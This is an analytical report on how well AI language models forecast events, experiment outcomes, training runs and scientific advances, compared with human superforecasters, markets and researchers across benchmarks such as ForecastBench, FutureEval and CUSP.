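The Pros still do better than the bots as individuals. In summer 2026, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Combining forecasts therefore seems to help the bots more than the Pros, but only if the bots are good. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the Pros.

About a hundred questions are too few to show whether the bots or the Pros forecast better when their scores are close. In spring, the margin of error ran from the bots being 4.9 points behind the Pros to 2.4 points ahead. At the worse end, the bots would give an event a 67 percent chance where the Pros give it 70. That difference would matter to a professional bettor but probably not to a company choosing a battery supplier.

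Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament in which they compete individually against the public. In spring 2026 a system from the company Preseen came third (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). One of Metaculus's own simple bots would have placed 33rd among 1,130 people. That rank overstates its performance, because most entrants skipped some questions. The bot would also have placed 33rd among the 54 people who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

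On 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, bots held first, fourth and fifth place and five of the top ten. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he treats the Cup as more of an exhibition than a strict test. A single season's ranking also depends a good deal on luck, and with many bots entered, at least one is likely to rank high by chance.

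### The dispute over parity

The strongest criticism of the ForecastBench result came from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a stake in the answer. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, while the systems keep improving and answer new questions, so only a statistical adjustment connects the two. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, and Good Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals.

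The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. For now, FutureEval is a better comparison, because its Pros were forecasting in 2026, on the same questions as the bots, and could talk to each other. The difference between the Pros and the bots was still too small to detect. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that Pros had led in every round "by a large margin", which was true through 2025 but not in the two rounds of 2026. The Pros are not Good Judgment's own teams, however, so those teams might do better.

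Good Judgment also objects to the questions. The market questions it found include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can answer both largely from databases, so they barely test judgment about new situations. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a survey in which some superforecasters raised another problem. The institute tests many systems every two weeks, so one will eventually pass the human mark by luck.

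In the same survey, the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The result in mid-2026 was a tie rather than a win, but all three dates now look too late.

Published scores can also mislead readers who compare them across dates. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) shows that the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, where 100 is perfect, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. The scale depends on the average difficulty of all the questions so far, which had risen.

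### Could a forecaster do as well by copying the market?

A system that knows the market price can score well on market questions without any insight. ForecastBench gives the price to models on its main leaderboard, as it did to the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues ranked GPT-4.5 as the best model on market questions, but it was mostly copying the prices it had seen. They found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

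The useful measure is *signal*, the information that makes a forecast more accurate than the base rate and the crowd forecast. Dominus tested for it in 423,396 forecasts on market questions settled by 11 August 2026. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did clearly worse than the market price. After a correction for multiple tests, none did clearly better.

The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who scored 0.083 on questions where the market scored 0.100. Each result would pass the usual test of significance if tested alone. Dominus thinks it is fair to test them alone because other people had singled out both before the analysis. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters but weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out for its high score on many of the same questions.

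The test was also harder than the headline suggests. Dominus compared forecasters with the price on the day forecasts were due, but the price they had seen was ten days older and less accurate (a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077). Copying the older price exactly would have failed the test. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 69 beat the older price, though Dominus doesn't work out how many of them were lucky.

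Most models would have scored higher by copying the price. On a scale where 100 is perfect and answering 50 percent to every question scores 50, the institute's own basic models scored about 51 without the price and 68 with it. They would have scored 71 by copying the price.

Alur and colleagues have the best evidence that a strong system adds information to market prices, because they could keep those prices from their system, the AIA Forecaster. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, it scored 0.126 and the market scored 0.111, where lower is better. But a weighted average of about one third system and two thirds market scored 0.106. The system's forecasts must have contained information that the price did not reflect, or at least had different errors. In the live test on 64 markets, the system scored 0.100 against the market's 0.111, a lead too small to mean much.

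*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a founder who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes him. Even if the story is true, it is weak evidence of how often such systems succeed, because people whose systems lost money are much less likely to talk about it at conferences.

In a narrower test described by Good Judgment, the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The system matched the market, and its written reasoning shows that it relied on market prices. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters put the chance of the September 2025 rate cut at 100 percent, while the market put it in the low 90s. The cut happened, but the superforecasters' greater confidence improved their Brier score on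 that decision by less than 0.01.

The evidence suggests that most systems add nothing to a good market price and that the best probably add a little. Adding a little is less impressive than beating the market outright, but it is about as much as superforecasters have managed on the same test.

### People forecasting with a model's help

A company can have people forecast with a model's help. In one experiment that Metaculus cites, 991 people made forecasts, and some of them could consult an assistant built on GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. People with the assistant were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than the control group. People who used a version designed to be overconfident and ignore base rates also improved, so part of the benefit may come simply from talking a question through.

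It's hard to know how far this applies to today's systems. GPT-4 forecast much worse than superforecasters on ForecastBench (0.131 against 0.081, where lower is better), but it could still help ordinary people. When a model is as good as the best forecasters, a person who overrules it may make the forecast worse. Something similar happened on ForecastBench when basic models adjusted market prices and made them less accurate.

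Skilled forecasters already use language models. Metaculus says its Pros do, so FutureEval compares bots working alone with people who have an unknown amount of machine help. De Neufville reports that a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. He thinks the open question is how much human supervision such a system still needs. Good Judgment, which keeps people involved in all its client work, says it has not found language models equal to its superforecasters in that work, though it acknowledges that the sample is small.

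### What the questions are like

Almost all this evidence comes from questions that could be settled within months. Two typical ones from FutureEval's spring round were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Each had a clear rule and a public source for the answer. Two thirds of the yes-or-no questions ended in no, usually because nothing had changed. A forecaster who gave each of them a 33 percent chance of yes would score 0.22.

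ForecastBench includes longer questions, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, but a question counts towards the market score only once its outcome is known. Of the 90 market questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024, 57 had an answer by August 2026, and the other 33 had not yet affected anyone's score. The questions that settle early are also a skewed sample. The Mars question, for example, can settle before its deadline only if somebody lands there.

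Many market questions were also nearly decided when the forecasters saw them. Dominus found that half had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100. By contrast, a contest between two battery chemistries with five years to run has no near-certain outcome and no heavily traded market to supply a starting price.

De Neufville used to think that machines would find judgment the hardest part of forecasting. He now suspects that people use judgment mostly because they lack the time for analysis, whereas a model can look up a base rate for nearly every part of a question. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment takes the opposite view, that machines look backward and people will keep an advantage where data is sparse and conditions are changing. There are plenty of records of how often central banks cut rates after a weak jobs report, but nobody has good records of how often a new technology with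 a few pilot customers displaces an established one. If Hatch is right, people should keep an advantage in forecasting such contests, while de Neufville's view implies that a model's advantage should shrink because there are few past cases to look up. Neither ForecastBench nor FutureEval tests this directly.

Extrapolating costs, one of the better methods for forecasting technology, may not need a language model. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found no proof that language models extend a series of numbers more accurately than specialised statistical models. In one study they cite, removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. A language model is more likely to help by finding the cost data and news of events that could break the trend.

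Decisions that depend on a technology contest also tend to raise conditional questions. A carmaker wants to know whether sodium-ion batteries will win, and also how its rivals' market share will change if it builds a sodium-ion factory. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The specialists he spoke to in November 2026 thought models were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. He also notes that both people and machines have kept underestimating progress in AI.

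Testing models directly on technology contests would take many contests. FutureEval's 99 questions left a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. If results varied as much between contests as between those questions, twenty contests would leave a margin of about 8 points, nearly as large as the Pros' lead at the end of 2024. Twenty contests that all finish within a year or two would also be hard to find.

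A forecaster can get around part of this by splitting a long contest into short questions, as Cassi's system does with its sub-questions. The best systems now match professionals on questions like whether a particular sodium-ion factory will open by June, or whether LFP's share in Europe will pass 15 percent this year. Answers to several such questions would show early which way a contest is moving. Somebody still has to judge how much each question matters to the final outcome, a skill that ForecastBench and FutureEval don't measure.

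## Can language models predict which of two methods will perform better?

The smallest technology contest compares two methods on one fixed test and gives an answer within days. Machine-learning researchers make thousands of these comparisons every year, because a paper on a new method nearly always compares it with older ones on shared tests called benchmarks. Researchers have used these results, along with their own experiments, to check whether language models can predict which method will do better before anyone runs the test.

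### Choosing between two published ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from papers at leading AI conferences. Both ideas in a pair were tested under the same conditions in the same paper, and the idea that won on more benchmarks counted as the better one. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model they mainly used.

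Without special training, GPT-4.1 picked the better idea about 52 percent of the time, and OpenAI's reasoning models did little better. Wen and colleagues call this no better than guessing, but they asked each question twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and marked it wrong if the two answers disagreed. Tossing a coin each time would score 25 percent, so the models may have had a little skill.

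Wen and colleagues then *fine-tuned* GPT-4.1, meaning they trained it further on one task, using 6,000 older pairs labelled only with which idea had won. Accuracy rose to 77 percent. Training the model to write out its reasoning before answering didn't help (48 percent), probably because the reasoning it learned from was poor. The full system also searched for related papers from before the cutoff and read them in full. When it read only the abstracts, it leaned towards older ideas.

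A system could score well on such pairs by always picking the newer idea, because papers seldom report that their new method lost. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas also had little effect. The system did favour specialised ideas, and its accuracy fell to 62 percent on pairs where the less specialised one had won.

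For a human comparison, 25 researchers in natural-language processing judged 45 pairs on topics they knew. Five people judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent), while the system was right on 29 (64.4 percent), a lead of only seven pairs. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen with hindsight, would have given 60 percent.

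The cleanest test used unpublished projects, so no model could have read the results. Researchers had spent about a hundred hours on each project, and half the ideas came from a language model. The system predicted 21 of the 33 pairs correctly (63.6 percent). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time. Each pair compared a new idea with the method it was meant to improve, so a forecaster who knew how often such ideas fail might have beaten chance without reading them.

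### Predicting how much a change will help

Picking the better of two ideas doesn't show how much better it is. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked models for numerical predictions. Their study, led by the company Autolab, used eight past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate program for a task, such as predicting taxi fares or recognising dog breeds.

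Each task started from a working program that would have placed near the middle of the field. Three models (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the Chinese model Kimi K3) each proposed four changes to it, then two further changes to each of the four new programs. This gave 12 ideas per model for each task, and 288 in all. The models had to aim half their ideas at improving the score and half at worsening it, using changes that a competent researcher might still propose. After 19 failures, 269 ideas remained.

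Bansal and colleagues then gave five models each task, the current program and its score, and the code of the proposed change, and had them predict the new score. Scores on different tasks use different units, so they divided every score change by σ, the standard deviation of the score changes on that task. They then fitted a line to the predicted changes against the actual ones. Its R², from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in predictions that the actual outcomes explain. Its slope is how much the predicted change rises, on average, for each unit of actual change.

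| Model | R² | Slope | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

About 43 percent of the changes improved the score, so a forecaster who always answered "worse" would have been right at most 57 percent of the time. All five models did better than that. Bansal and colleagues also calculate that running only the idea Opus 5.5 ranked highest would achieve about 70 percent of the gain from running the best idea, with both gains measured relative to an average idea. For Kimi K3 the figure is 36 percent.

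Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on detecting toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. Even among small machine-learning tasks, a model's accuracy on one kind of problem is a weak guide to its accuracy on another.

Every slope is below 1, which means that all five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2σ on average and Kimi K3 about 0.5σ. Forecasts like these make a breakthrough look like an ordinary good idea. Suppose one change would gain 2σ and its rival 1σ. Opus 5.5's predictions for the two would differ by about 0.6σ on average, and its typical error on each is also about 0.6σ. If those errors follow a bell curve, it would rank the two correctly only about three times in four.

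Stretching the forecasts to fix this, as the AIA Forecaster does with hedged probabilities, would be a mistake. The slope shows what a model predicted for changes of a given actual size, but somebody using the forecast needs the average result for a given prediction. Dividing R² by the slope gives that result, about 0.8 for Opus 5.5 and between 0.6 and 0.75 for the others. So when Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 1σ, the actual gain averaged about 0.8σ, which means its forecasts were already slightly too large. It missed large effects because the descriptions of those changes gave little sign of them, and rescaling can't add that information. Some of the large effects may also have been luck, because Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once.

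Two of their examples show the difference. In a task about requests for free pizza, one idea was to add a column based on who had given the pizza, where known, which partly reveals the answer. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96σ, and the actual gain was 2.75σ. In the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra suggested making one setting ten times stronger, expecting this to worsen the score. Opus 5.5 agreed and predicted a loss of 1.29σ, but the score improved by 1σ.

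### Past experiments help more than longer reasoning

Bansal and colleagues gave their models no earlier results to learn from. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such results help. It calls a language model that predicts an experiment's result before anyone runs it a *research world model*. The paper's 2,653 experiments covered nine settings, from training small language models to making a finished model run faster, and took about 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 AI chips.

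The score measures how well the predicted order of the experiments matched the actual order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.51 across five settings without records of other experiments in the same setting, and 0.77 with those records in its prompt. Two ordinary statistical methods that used the same records did worse in every setting.

Records mattered more than the choice of model or the amount of reasoning. In one setting, Opus 5 scored 0.65 at its highest reasoning effort without records and 0.89 at its lowest effort with them. Among thirteen models given the same test, the weakest with records (0.64) scored higher than the strongest without them (0.62). In the Autolab study, longer reasoning raised Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49 but did not help the two weakest models.

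Records from other settings also helped, though less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 across five settings in which researchers train a language model from scratch. When Wang and colleagues had the model choose three of sixteen experiments, these records roughly halved how far its choices fell short of the best one. They improved the model's ranking of the experiments more than its estimates of their gains, where the average error fell by only 7 percent.

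In one case, such records misled a statistical method that looked for similar past experiments. Muon is an *optimizer*, a rule for adjusting a network's weights during training. Changes involving Muon had mostly helped in other settings, so the method predicted that a Muon variant would help in a setting called Nanochat. The variant hurt because Nanochat's standard recipe already used Muon. Opus 5 without any records predicted almost exactly how much it would hurt, because it could read the recipe and see what the change would replace.

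The most useful information was a detailed log of similar experiments in the same setting. This is a problem for forecasting technology contests, because companies keep most such logs private and a new technology has only a short one. An outsider who asks a public model to compare two rival chip designs is relying on a model without these records, and the tested model did worse without them.

### Forecasting the rest of a training run

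Sometimes forecasters can use early results from a test that is already under way. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs. They showed forecasters the first 20 percent of each run's curve, along with its settings, description and code, and asked them to predict the rest. The skill score is 0 for repeating the last value seen and 1 for a perfect forecast.

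On the *loss*, a measure of error that usually falls smoothly during training, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program, which uses only the numbers, scored 0.62. Smooth curves are largely predictable from their earlier values. On the noisier rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, the language model led by 0.43 to 0.13. Part of that lead came from reading the description and code. All the forecasters did worse on sparsely logged runs from hobbyists and others.

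None of the methods reliably caught runs that were about to fail. When the failure was only 2 percent of the planned training away, the best language models ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one about three times in four. They did worse when the failure was further away.

Zhao and colleagues also built a test in which the early curve did not help predict the winner. They trained 72 copies of a small language model, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the part forecasters could see. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 named the better run in all 36 pairs. Picking whichever run was ahead at that point would have been right 46 percent of the time. This is narrow evidence, because every pair tested the same change, which stopped part of the network from learning, and the pairs differed from one another only in training settings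 and random starting point. On a subtler difference, the length of the final stage in which training slows down, Opus 5 was right in 73 percent of 33 pairs.

These forecasts can save money. In ten groups of pretraining runs, continuing only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol favoured would have given a result very close to the best. Doing as well by continuing the early leaders would have required continuing a quarter to a half of the runs. The forecasts gave no such advantage for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

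Related runs again improved the forecasts. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full curves of three similar past runs cut its error by 39 percent, whereas letting models run code and search the literature helped little. Zhao and colleagues expect forecasts to be hardest for designs that nobody has tried, because a model then has to work out the effect from the mechanism instead of recalling it.

### When nobody runs the experiment

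Some research doesn't produce a score that a model could predict. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research, where a project's value often depends on risks from systems that don't exist yet. It therefore had to treat experts' preferences as the correct answers.

A language model wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and the lowest-scoring model agreed about 41 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then among the strongest models on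 general tests, agreed close to 50 percent of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the order of the models means little, but none matched the experts.

The models seem to have failed partly because they misunderstood the task. Many proposals answered the same question, and the researchers had instructions not to dwell on how well they answered it, but the models dwelt on this anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. The models' answers also shifted by up to 25 percentage points depending on which proposal came first.

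This evidence doesn't establish that models can predict results but lack judgment, partly because the experts often disagreed with one another. Before discussion, and without filtering for confidence, they agreed 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. They spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* thought that neither people nor models had the resources for a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the experts may sometimes have been right. Experts in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than chance at predicting measured results.

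The fine-tuned system beat those experts, so models may do better relative to people when an experiment determines the answer. A technology contest also ends in a measured result, but that result comes years later, and until then a forecaster gets no more feedback than the researchers who scored safety proposals.

### What a fixed test leaves out

The tests in these studies were small. Autolab stopped every run after 15 minutes, and the language models that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch had between 100 and 190 million weights, far fewer than leading models have. A method that performs better at this scale can perform worse at a larger one. Suppose method A starts with an error rate of 20 percent and method B with 30 percent, and every tenfold increase in data cuts A's rate by a twentieth of its current value and B's by three tenths. With ten times the data, A still has the lower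 error rate, at 19 percent against 21, but with a hundred times the data, B does, at about 15 percent against 18.

Something like this happened when neural networks overtook support vector machines. Forecasting that from small tests would have required running both methods at several sizes and extending the trends.

A fixed test also compares both methods as they are on one day, but in a real contest engineers keep improving them, often by different amounts, as they did with optical lithography after 1977. The studies examine what happens when somebody changes one thing in a working program, whereas a rival technology changes nearly everything.

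Which technology wins also depends on cost, supply and adoption, which these tests leave out. NMC batteries store more energy than LFP batteries but have a smaller market share, so a correct prediction about energy storage would have pointed to the wrong winner. Opus 5.5 got the direction right 82 percent of the time. If the better performer wins 70 percent of two-way contests, a forecaster who picks the better performer that often would name the winner about 63 percent of the time (0.82 × 0.70 + 0.18 × 0.30). If the better performer won only 55 percent of contests, the same forecaster would be right 53 percent of the time, little better than chance.

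## Can they predict which approach a field or a market will adopt?

Benchmark comparisons don't measure adoption, but several studies from 2026 tested whether models can predict which advances scientists will publish, what researchers will work on next, and which products the public will pay for. None follows a contest between approaches from start to finish, but each covers part of one.

### Advances in science

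The largest of these tests is CUSP, from *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It covers 4,760 advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. Most came from the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the rest were widely read AI papers and new records on AI benchmarks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, turned them into 17,429 questions of four types. Wu and colleagues scored six models on advances that appeared after each model's knowledge cutoff. Newer models have since overtaken all six.

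One set of questions covers a painkiller study from December 2025, which found that a new type of compound strengthened the effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening fentanyl's side effects on the heart and breathing. Models had to predict whether a method would achieve this by December 2025, choose the approach behind it from four options, propose an approach of their own, and predict the month the result would appear. GPT-5.4, the newest of the six models, answered no to the first question, chose the wrong approach and predicted November 2029.

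GPT-5.4 did much better than this on average, at least at choosing the approach. The table gives each model's scores. A language model rated from 0 to 10 how well the models' own proposals matched the real approach.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Yes/no questions right | Right approach out of four | Match of own proposal | Months late, mean | Months late, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 49% | 79% | 3.3 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
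| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 53% | 70% | 2.3 | 12.6 | 13 |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 48% | 59% | 2.3 | 15.7 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 52% | 53% | 2.2 | 35.9 | 26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 53% | 47% | 2.1 | 25.6 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 45% | 43% | 2.2 | 4.9 | 4 |

### Whether and when an advance will happen

On the yes/no questions, every model did worse than always answering "no", which would have been right 57 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues paired real advances with altered versions that nobody had reported, and 3,656 of the 6,411 questions were about altered versions. If the two groups are weighted equally, always answering "no" scores 50 percent, and the models still scored between 48 and 52 percent.

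The models mostly leaned toward yes or toward no, whether an advance was real or altered. Llama 3.3 answered yes to 93 percent of the real advances and 91 percent of the altered ones. GPT-OSS-20B answered yes to 18 percent of the real ones and 22 percent of the altered ones. Even GPT-5.4 barely distinguished them, answering yes to 64 percent of the real ones and 60 percent of the altered ones.

But the altered questions can be very close to the real ones. One real advance was a film one micrometre thick that blocks electromagnetic interference by about 70 decibels, and the altered question raised the figure to 75. A sensible forecaster might give 70 decibels a 30 percent chance and 75 a 25 percent chance, answer "no" to both, and be right half the time. Scoring the probabilities, for example with the Brier score, would have given some credit for rating the real advance as more likely. So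 these questions test whether a model can guess an exact threshold more than whether it can judge what is feasible.

GPT-5.4 did badly on them even when it could look up the answers. In a test on 500 of the advances, its accuracy on the 123 that dated from after its cutoff was 53 percent without search and 55 percent with unrestricted web search. GPT-4o reached 78 percent across all 500 with the same access, so the answers could often be found. In one case GPT-5.4 found the right paper, on how metal particles interact with the material that supports them, but overlooked a condition about particle size that the altered question had added. A forecaster that missed a similar condition in a resolution rule could misjudge a technology contest, for example by counting a semi-solid battery as solid-state.

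People answered questions about 100 AI advances more accurately than GPT-4o when both had the same search results from before the event. People got 73 percent of the yes/no questions and 67 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, while GPT-4o got 52.5 and 40 percent. However, the people answered after the advances had happened. Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised, but someone who half remembers a paper may still lean towards the right answer. GPT-4o was also one of the weaker models tested, so the comparison gives little evidence of how people would do against the best current systems.

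Five of the six models predicted dates that were, on average, at least nine months too late. The exception, Llama 3.3, seems to have been lucky, because its answers clustered around mid-2025 and the advances fell near that date.

Part of the lateness arises because Wu and colleagues could only include advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a certain kind of advance is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next four years, so a good forecaster predicts a date two years away. If the test includes only advances that arrived in the first year, this forecaster's dates will be a year and a half late on average, even though the forecaster made no mistake. The late dates therefore don't prove that models resist hype.

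Some of the lateness in the models' forecasts is probably real. In April 2026 the record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents operate a computer, was 79.6 percent, and Wu and colleagues asked the models when it would reach 83 percent. All of them gave dates after May 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4 percent. This is one case, but here nobody knew the answer when the models made their forecasts, and it fits the wider tendency to underestimate AI progress.

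### How much the 79 percent is worth

The most relevant test for technology contests is choosing the right approach out of four, because a contest also gives a forecaster a short list of contenders. GPT-5.4 chose correctly about three times as often as chance. It was also well calibrated on these questions, with an average confidence of 85 percent and an accuracy of 82 percent, including advances from before its cutoff.

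But GPT-4o wrote the three wrong options after it had seen the right one. It was told to make them plausible, equally long and similar in tone, and Grok-3 removed questions whose wrong options were too easy. Even so, a strong model might be able to tell the right option, which came from a real paper, from the invented ones without knowing which approach would work. People who checked a sample of the questions that passed this filter agreed with keeping about 86 percent of the multiple-choice ones, the lowest share of the four question types.

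GPT-5.4's accuracy was only about four points lower after its cutoff than before it. A model that was merely remembering papers should have dropped further, but the small drop could also mean that something in the wording revealed the answers. Showing models the four options without the question would help to test this, because a model that still scored above 25 percent would be responding to the wording.

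The horizon was also short, because only advances from September 2025 to March 2026 came after GPT-5.4's cutoff. Those seven months supplied 1,834 of the 6,411 yes/no questions, enough for a fairly precise score. But much of the work behind a paper in *Nature* is already under way seven months before publication, and rival groups may have published partial results by then. The experts who picked immersion lithography in January 2004 had the same advantage.

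When models had to propose an approach themselves, they did much worse. GPT-5.4's proposals scored 3.3 out of 10 for matching the real approach, which on the judges' scale means roughly the right area without the key details. GPT-4o's scored 2.2. Specificity rose much more, from 2.9 for GPT-4o to 6.2 for GPT-5.4, so a reader could easily mistake the extra detail for better prediction.

The low match scores call for some caution too, because the overall marks from the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, correlated only weakly with those of three human experts on 60 examples (0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Proposals also lost marks for differing from the published approach, even if they would have worked. That penalty suits forecasting, though, because the aim is to predict which approach people will use.

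The difference between choosing from a list of competing technologies and proposing one matters most when the list is incomplete. The chip industry's 2001 plan, for example, left out immersion lithography.

In energy storage, the subject closest to the battery contests, the six models chose the right approach an average of 62 percent of the time across about 25 advances. Their predicted dates were off by at least 20 months on average, among the worst in materials science. That is a problem for a carmaker, which needs to know both which battery to choose and when it will be ready.

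CUSP also doesn't measure adoption directly. A paper shows that an approach worked once, in one laboratory, and several of the rejected options might also have worked. Wu and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings extend to whole fields or paradigms. They have written one such question about the future, on whether a non-transformer design will lead the MMLU-Pro benchmark by December 2028.

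### What researchers will work on next

Researchers usually begin to adopt an approach by writing papers about it, so forecasting a field's next papers is one way to forecast adoption. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for this, built from about 98,000 AI papers posted between October 2023 and September 2025. The dataset also includes the earlier papers that these drew on and their authors' previous work, for a total of 502,000 papers. Its seven forecasting tasks include predicting who will work together, how often other researchers will cite a paper, which pairs of papers later work will combine, and which topics will grow.

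The most demanding task is to write the title and abstract of a future paper, given the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers that most influenced it. A judge model scores the answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the real abstract. The judge agreed with experts' rankings about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Unrelated paper from the same broad category | 1.27 |
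| Qwen3 8B, after fine-tuning on earlier papers | 3.99 |
| One of the influential earlier papers, copied | 4.31 |
| GPT-4o | 4.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.04 |
| GPT-5 | 5.64 |
| GPT-5 as an agent that can search the earlier literature | 5.86 |
| Paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 |

GPT-5, run as an agent, scored highest, at 5.86 out of 10. Copying out one of the earlier papers scores 4.31, so GPT-5 gained only about a quarter of the points that separate copying from a perfect answer. The fine-tuned model scored lower than copying.

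Some predictions were very good. A real paper from September 2025 found a direction in a language model's internal activity that shows when a question can't be answered from the text provided. Given only the earlier papers, the GPT-5 agent described nearly the same idea, including an experiment that shifts the activity along that direction to make the model decline to answer, and scored 9. GPT-4o proposed a general system for handling questions with false assumptions and scored 4.

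Even these scores overstate the models' ability, because Ajith and colleagues told them which earlier papers mattered. A researcher in 2024 had tens of thousands of recent papers to choose from, and picking out the six that belong together is a large part of the discovery. Giving the models those papers is like telling a forecaster in 2001 that the winning technology would combine an existing laser with a layer of water.

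Ajith and colleagues also removed this help. They linked their models so that one chose the collaborators, another chose the earlier papers and a third wrote the abstracts, and ran the chain for twelve simulated months. The simulated papers were consistently less varied and less novel than those people wrote in the same period. This is a serious weakness for forecasting which technology will win. A model whose predictions stay close to what is already common will do well while the leading approach keeps its lead, but it will probably underestimate the chances of an outsider such as neural networks in 2011.

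Li, Tang and colleagues set an easier task in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (September 2026). They divided recent machine-learning papers into 52 topics, such as medical imaging and reinforcement learning, and chose twelve monthly cutoffs from July 2024 to June 2025, which gave 624 tests. In each test, a model was given a topic's papers up to the cutoff and predicted up to five ideas that researchers would pursue. An idea counted as a hit if GPT-4.1-mini judged that a paper from roughly the next four months addressed the same problem with much the same method.

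At least one of GPT-4.1's ideas came true in 76 percent of the tests when the model first condensed recent papers into one paragraph and forecast from that, compared with 49 percent when it forecast directly from up to twenty abstracts. Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model, reached 95 percent with the summary method.

A list of five ideas gives a model five chances to match a later paper, and there were 313 later papers on average. Only about 30 percent of GPT-4.1's individual ideas were hits. Five independent ideas with a 30 percent chance each would produce at least one hit 83 percent of the time, so a rate of 76 percent is unremarkable.

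Qwen2.5 seems to have scored higher partly because its ideas were broader. Li and colleagues had a model rate how broad each idea was, without showing it the later papers. On a scale from 0 (very specific) to 12 (very general), ideas from GPT-4.1's summaries averaged 3.6 and those from the two Qwen2.5 models about 6.5. Across all rated forecasts, the broadest ideas were hits 41 percent of the time and the narrowest 21 percent. Li and colleagues can't say how much of Qwen2.5's lead comes from breadth.

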